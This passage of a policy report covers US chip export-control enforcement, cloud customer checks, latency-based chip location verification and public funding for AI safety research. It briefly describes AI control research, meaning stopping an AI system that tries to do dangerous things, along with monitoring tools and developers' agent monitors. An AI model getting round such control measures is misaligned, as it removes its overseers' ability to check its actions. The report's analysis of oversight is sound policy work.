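BIS's enforcement unit has 299 positions and $122 million for the 2026 financial year, and it covers all controlled exports, not just chips. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in $122 million in about three hours, judging by the quarterly revenue of $89 billion that EconoTimes reports. BIS has only 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad. Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger".

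Congress has been slow to fund the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested $303 million and 830 positions for 2026, but BIS received $235 million (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026). For 2027 it wants $450 million and 1,077 positions, including 290 more agents and 38 engineers who can assess technology and act as expert witnesses, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. The enforcement unit would more than double, to 669 positions, with 65 officials abroad.

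A House bill would provide the full $450 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. But Congress has not finished its spending bills, and current funding expires on 11 December 2026. Trapnell (2026) reports in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that a Republican senator expects only a temporary extension until February or March. Such extensions normally keep spending at existing levels, so BIS will probably have to start enforcing the November rule on its old budget. Data centres that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies have until mid-February to get a licence, which will add to BIS's work.

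BIS's funding has not been secure either. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million, more than 10 percent of the bureau's budget, and Democratic senators called this illegal, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. GAO found that BIS had grown from 403 to 585 funded positions between 2013 and 2024 but had no long-term plan for the staff it needs.

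Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argues in Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. This is plausible, since penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But fines are a poor measure of how well BIS oversees compute. The three large settlements Kessler described to Congress involved chipmaking equipment, design software, and automotive software and electronics, not hidden clusters of AI chips. If BIS had to justify its budget with fines, its agents would have good reason to pursue rich American companies instead of small smuggling firms with few assets.

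BIS also appears to be losing contact with the companies it relies on for information. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) says that government training and outreach have slowed as penalties have risen. Powers's *Mind the Gap* (2026) also describes less engagement with industry. An exporter that does not understand the rules is less likely to recognise a suspicious order and report it.

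### Customer checks by cloud providers

Most organisations that use a lot of compute rent it. Cloud companies can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, so they can estimate the maximum size of the customer's training run without reading its data. Banks must check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions, and Egan and Heim proposed a similar scheme for cloud companies in 2023. The Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers in January 2024, but the Biden administration left office without finishing it.

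The November 2026 rule has a similar effect, but less directly. A data-centre operator that wants more American chips must now know who ultimately owns its customers. BIS can investigate, but the operator does the checking. An operator that already serves Chinese companies and does not get a licence may face restrictions on future chip supplies. This is a serious threat to a company that plans to expand, but a much weaker one if it already has all the chips it wants.

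Ownership is also difficult to check. A customer may be a new company in Singapore whose parent is registered in a country that does not publish company owners. Megaspeed attracted suspicion for at least two years, and the public still doesn't know who controls it. A cloud company has less power to investigate than a government and loses a customer if it finds a problem.

Other governments can help, but the effects on them may be severe. Malaysia is working with Singapore and the United States against smuggling. Bankers there say about half of the financing deals for planned data centres have stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). This gives Malaysia a strong reason to show that it knows where its chips are, but it may also start looking for suppliers outside the United States.

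### Checks on where chips are

The traditional method is to send someone to look. Inspectors do not need to examine every chip if they have a list of what should be there and choose which ones to check at random. Suppose a data centre should hold 10,000 chips but has secretly sold 500 of them. The chance that an inspector who checks n chips finds at least one missing is about

1 − 0.95^n.

Fist and Grunewald proposed a chip register with random inspections in 2023. If 5 percent of a large owner's registered chips were missing, a random check of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. This suggests that inspections would need fairly few people, but without a register, inspectors have nothing reliable to compare the chips with. They also need to check serial numbers, because the owner could borrow chips for the day of the inspection.

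Chips could also report their own location. Brass and Aarne described one method in 2024. A trusted server sends a chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers in t milliseconds is at most

d = 200 × t / 2 kilometres

away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds must be within 400 kilometres. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, could not answer in less than 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can slow the answer down but can't speed it up, so delays never make a distant chip look close.

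Someone who extracts a chip's key could answer the location check from a different computer. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, though officials would then know which chips to look for. Even a perfect location check would not reveal that a Chinese company was renting a chip in Malaysia.

Nvidia developed location software in 2025, but it is optional for customers, and smugglers are unlikely to use it. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress the same year, would require location checks on exported chips and make sellers report any that had moved. Nvidia has objected to government-mandated controls in its chips because they could create security flaws. This concern is fair for a remote off switch, but much less so for a location check in which the chip only sends a signed reply to a message.

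| | Status in late 2026 | Who collects the information | Who verifies it | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting thresholds | In force in the EU and California | Developers, about their own models | The AI Office; California's attorney general | Fines |
| Export controls | In force, and wider since November | Exporters and chip sellers | BIS, sometimes with foreign police | Fines, prosecution or loss of supply |
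| Cloud customer checks | Mostly indirect, through the November rule | Data-centre operators | BIS, if it investigates | Possible loss of future chips |
| Location checks | Some inspections; electronic checks are optional | Inspectors, or software on the chip | BIS; the seller for electronic checks | No separate penalty unless someone moved the chip illegally |

### Public supercomputers are a different matter

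Many governments count public computers among their achievements in AI. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips and could reach the EU's training threshold in about 53 days if it did nothing else. Europe's largest public machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 similar chips and would take about 12 days. In the United States, the National Science Foundation has led a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) since January 2024. The pilot gives researchers time on government computers and on machines and cloud services that companies donate.

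These programmes help researchers who could not otherwise afford to study large models, but they give a government information only about its own users. Britain could double the size of Isambard-AI without learning anything about a private data centre nearby. A national strategy that lists only public supercomputers under "compute" therefore has no plan for oversight.

Public machines could still help a government learn to oversee private ones. The people who manage them know what power use and network traffic to expect from a large training run. They could let inspectors practise on real equipment and test location checks before a law requires them. This would cost little because the machines and staff are already there.

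### Do thresholds miss the models that matter?

A common objection to training thresholds is that good models need less and less compute. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24.

This is only a third of the EU threshold. Yet DeepSeek built R1, one of the California report's examples of a frontier model, on top of V3. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, matching a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take only an eighth as many in two years. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which saves them much of the work of discovering how to solve hard problems.

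Supporters reply that officials only need the threshold to decide where to look first. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute is a good initial filter because developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas they can't test a model until it exists. The EU's law lets the Commission add a model below the threshold if its capabilities are similar to those of models above it, and change the threshold as technology improves. These powers answer much of the objection, provided that someone at the AI Office is testing smaller models and notices when one should be added.

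Frontier developers also benefit from better methods, and have mostly used them to build stronger models instead of spending less. Compute thresholds are therefore likely to keep catching the most capable models for some time. They will be much worse at catching a less capable model that can still help with a cyberattack, especially if its developer releases it for anyone to download.

Another objection is that a model can improve when it uses more compute to answer a question, as British testers found when they gave AI agents a larger token allowance. A training threshold does not count this compute, but controls on chips still cover it because the same chips train and run models. The November rule counts the computing power a customer can use, whatever the customer does with it. A company that wants to run a hundred thousand AI agents at once will need a large data centre, which officials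 could find in the same way as a training cluster.

Governments could not track everyone who runs a downloaded model, because many open-weight models can run on a single server and no government could inspect every server of that size. Even a complete chip register would not help much, because most owners of such servers use them for ordinary work. A government has to test these models to find out what they can do.

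## Has public funding built a lasting AI safety research community?

Public money has helped start AI safety research in several countries, but private donors now commit far more. It is too early to say whether the public programmes will last. Britain has committed about £95 million to outside research since 2024, some of it from private partners. In 2026 the chief scientist of its AI Security Institute left to lead a nonprofit that had won a single private grant larger than that £95 million.

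### Why companies may do too little

The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out two questions that the institute funds work on. One is how to stop an AI system from doing dangerous things even if it tries to, which researchers call control. The other is how to design systems that do not try, which is the core of alignment. Safety research also includes better tests, and ways to protect hospitals or power grids when AI fails.

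As with chipmaking, some of the benefits of this research go to rivals. The public also gains from accidents that never happen. Suppose a method costs $10 million to develop, saves each of five developers $3 million and spares the public $20 million of harm. One developer acting alone would lose money:

3 − 10 = −$7 million.

Everyone together would gain:

(5 × 3) + 20 − 10 = +$25 million.

The five developers could still share the cost and come out ahead, much as SEMATECH's members did. But if the method saved each of them only $1 million, even a consortium would not pay for it, although society would still gain $15 million.

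Companies do a lot of safety research because a model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell. They are more likely to neglect work that has no early use in a product, or that might show a product is unsafe. Resolution, a nonprofit led by the institute's former chief scientist, argues that companies' safety research has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. Resolution is competing for the same researchers, so it has an interest in this view. But OpenAI made a similar point when it gave $7.5 million to a British public fund. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that OpenAI wants to support ideas from outside the leading companies.

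### What governments have paid for

| Programme | Began | Money | Recipients | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI safety grants, Britain | 2024 | About £4m | 20 projects | No known evaluation |
| Challenge Fund, Britain | 2025 | £5m | Universities and nonprofits | No known evaluation |
| Alignment Project, Britain and partners | 2025 | £27m, partly private | 60 projects in 8 countries | Too early to judge |
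| Safeguarded AI, Britain | 2024 | £59m | Universities, companies and others | Theory and early tools |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | C$50m over five years, including its own costs | Mostly Canadian researchers | No known evaluation |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, United States | 2023 | $10.9m in first awards | University teams | No known evaluation |
| ELSA, EU | 2022 | Under €10m | A European research network | No known evaluation |

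The British institute began with small grants for studying what happens when AI enters systems such as finance and healthcare. It expected to make about 20 exploratory awards and then invite larger bids, according to AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*. C2D3's *AI Safety Institute* gives the size of these grants as £200,000 for 12 months, which is long enough to try out an idea but too short to train a doctoral student.

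The £5 million Challenge Fund followed in March 2025 (Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*). Recipients normally get their money monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones (AI Security Institute's *Grants*). This protects the taxpayer, but it favours universities over small nonprofits that cannot cover several weeks of salaries themselves.

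The Alignment Project is much larger. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million from the institute and partners in government, business and philanthropy, and later grew to £27 million. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The average is about £450,000 per project.

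Some of the money went to people from other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, for instance, are studying how rules and incentives could shape how AI systems behave. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. Another grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

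OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the £27 million, or 21 percent, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also partners. The institute tests models from some of these companies. It depends on their money much less than the FDA depends on drug company fees, but it should publish who decides on grants and whether donors have any say.

There is less evidence from other governments. Canada's institute offered up to $1 million through CIFAR to Canadian researchers in the Alignment Project (CIFAR, 2025). The US National Science Foundation's programme also drew on philanthropic money. In July 2025, a week before Britain launched its fund, the White House called for more research on controlling and understanding AI (Transformer, *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*). The EU funds a good deal of research on "trustworthy" AI, but inconsistent labelling makes it hard to separate the safety work from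 the rest.

### A programme that changed direction

ARIA, the British agency behind Safeguarded AI, funds risky research and gives its programme directors unusual freedom. Safeguarded AI originally aimed to use mathematical proof to make AI safe. People would write a precise description of, say, a power grid and of what must never happen to it. An AI system would then propose a way to run the grid, with a proof that it met the requirements, and a small trusted program would check the proof. The guarantee would only be as good as the description of the grid, so much of the early money went to mathematicians studying how to write such descriptions.

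In 2025 ARIA invited bids to lead the machine-learning part of the programme, with a budget of £18 million (DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025)). It cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to fund. He also thought ARIA would probably have rejected every bid.

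ARIA later dropped a planned second call, on uses such as energy grids and supply chains. It had wanted to show that people could use powerful AI through a safer, restricted interface, but by then comparable AI was openly available. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the new aim as building free tools that let AI agents write software and prove it correct, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over.

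These look like sensible decisions. Japan's Fifth Generation project kept to its approach for ten years, whereas ARIA changed course after less than two. But teams lost the work they had put into bids, and may be slower to apply next time. The programme has also moved closer to ordinary software security, which is valuable but less useful for working out how to control a very capable AI system.

ARIA's results are hard to judge from outside. ARIA's *Funded projects* marks some of the theory projects as closed and others as active, but a closed project may just have finished on time. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) says the agency introduced a yearly evaluation of its programmes and received a clean audit opinion. That opinion means ARIA accounted for its money properly, but the audit didn't assess whether the research worked. No independent evaluation of Safeguarded AI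 seems to be public.

### How private money compares

The largest private funder is Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

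Over the same three years, the four British programmes in the table committed about £95 million ($127 million), roughly a twelfth of what Coefficient Giving committed. This somewhat overstates the gap, because Coefficient Giving's total covers a wider range of work and the British total excludes government-employed researchers. But even with the AI Security Institute's whole budget for those years added, the British total would be only about a quarter of Coefficient Giving's.

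Resolution's grant is worth up to $160 million. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $52 million of this depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The announcement does not say how many years the money must last. Over three years, the full grant would come to $53 million a year, and the guaranteed part to $36 million. The Alignment Project's £27 million would come to about $12 million a year over the same period, shared among all 60 projects.

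The British government also promised the institute £120 million in October 2026 for testing, research and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes this as additional money and converts it to $161 million, almost exactly the size of Resolution's grant. Only part of it can go to outside researchers.

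Private funders are also faster. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation, whereas the Alignment Project announced its awards more than five months after applications closed. The slower process had advantages, since anyone eligible could apply, and expert reviewers and a separate board assessed the full proposals. A typical Coefficient Giving grant needs approval from just one person besides the main investigator. This works well when the funder already knows the best people, but is more likely to miss good researchers the funder has never met.

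Private money is not necessarily more secure either. Resolution has only one funder so far, and it hopes that more philanthropy will come from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's stock market listing. If that money comes, a good deal of independent safety research will depend on wealth from the companies that researchers may need to criticise.

### Why the institute's chief scientist left

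Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to join the British institute in December 2023 and started work in April 2024. In *Reflections on AISI*, he calls it his favourite job to date and says he is leaving for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He planned to stay on as an adviser. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates Resolution's founding to June 2026, and Resolution's launch post still listed Irving as the institute's chief scientist, so he seems to have moved around the middle of 2026, after a little over two years in the job.

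His departure alone is weak evidence that government cannot keep good people, because higher pay would not have changed where his family lived. The loss of several of his colleagues on the institute's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, is more worrying. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau helped found Resolution, and more researchers from the team joined them.

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute said that a second round would open that summer. By August, *The Alignment Project* carried a notice that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The notice gives no reason, but the departures may have contributed. The institute's researchers had spent weeks helping shortlisted applicants improve their proposals, and fewer were left to do this.

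Such moves may do little harm to the field as a whole. ITRI also lost many engineers to private companies, but they stayed in Taiwan's industry, whereas Resolution's main office is in Berkeley, California. Britain will still benefit, because Resolution will have some staff in London and plans to publish most of its work, but the British government can no longer decide what these researchers work on.

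### What would show lasting capacity

The number of people who stay in the field is a better measure than the number of grants. The Alignment Project has an unusually good way to measure this, because it turned down 41 of its 101 shortlisted applications. A few years from now, the institute could calculate

effect = share of funded researchers still in the field − share of rejected ones still in the field.

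Suppose that, at follow-up, 70 percent of funded project leaders still work on alignment, compared with 44 percent of rejected applicants. If the rejected applicants show how many would have stayed without a grant, the grants would appear to have kept about 26 percent of the funded leaders in the field. Reviewers presumably chose the stronger applicants, who were more likely to stay anyway, so even this figure would be too high. Comparing applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it would reduce this bias and cost little more than a survey.

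Shared tools such as Inspect are the clearest success so far. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that governments, companies and academics also use the institute's ControlArena, software for experiments on controlling AI agents. But the institute's own staff led this work, so it provides little evidence about the value of grants to outsiders.

Britain's record on repeat funding is weaker. It has launched a new scheme almost every year, each with a different name and focus, and has not repeated the Alignment Project on schedule. A young researcher deciding whether to enter the field would probably prefer a smaller grant competition that opened every year.

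There is some evidence that developers use the findings of publicly funded research. Irving recalls that when the institute began studying control, no developer had such defences, so his colleagues had to simulate them and try to defeat them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors that review what their AI agents have done, though they might have built these anyway. The 60 alignment projects have had too little time to produce comparable results.

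### Fund outsiders or employ researchers?

Irving used to think most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies, because they had the best models. He now calls this "a bad take". Some experiments need a company's full access, but he thinks companies share too many assumptions and leave other promising strategies untried. Outside researchers can also speak more freely. If Resolution finds that alignment is harder than people hope, it wants to publicise the obstacles loudly, which would be awkward for a company's employees and perhaps for civil servants.

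Researchers inside government have more direct influence. In Irving's first few days, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the safety commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. The institute's directors have also written directly to the prime minister. A university researcher with a grant would rarely have that access or be able to test an unreleased model.

Whether a government should do safety research itself or fund outside teams depends on the kind of research. Where companies already have defences, such as safeguards against biological misuse, government researchers with access to the models are well placed to try to break them. Nobody knows which approach will align much more capable systems, so it makes sense to fund many outside teams with different ideas. A government still needs to keep some good experts of its own to choose those teams and understand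 what they find.

Governments could do the most good by training new researchers. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers, and it does not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. If a junior post costs £100,000 a year with overheads, a government could fund 50 posts for five years with £25 million, slightly less than the Alignment Project's first round.
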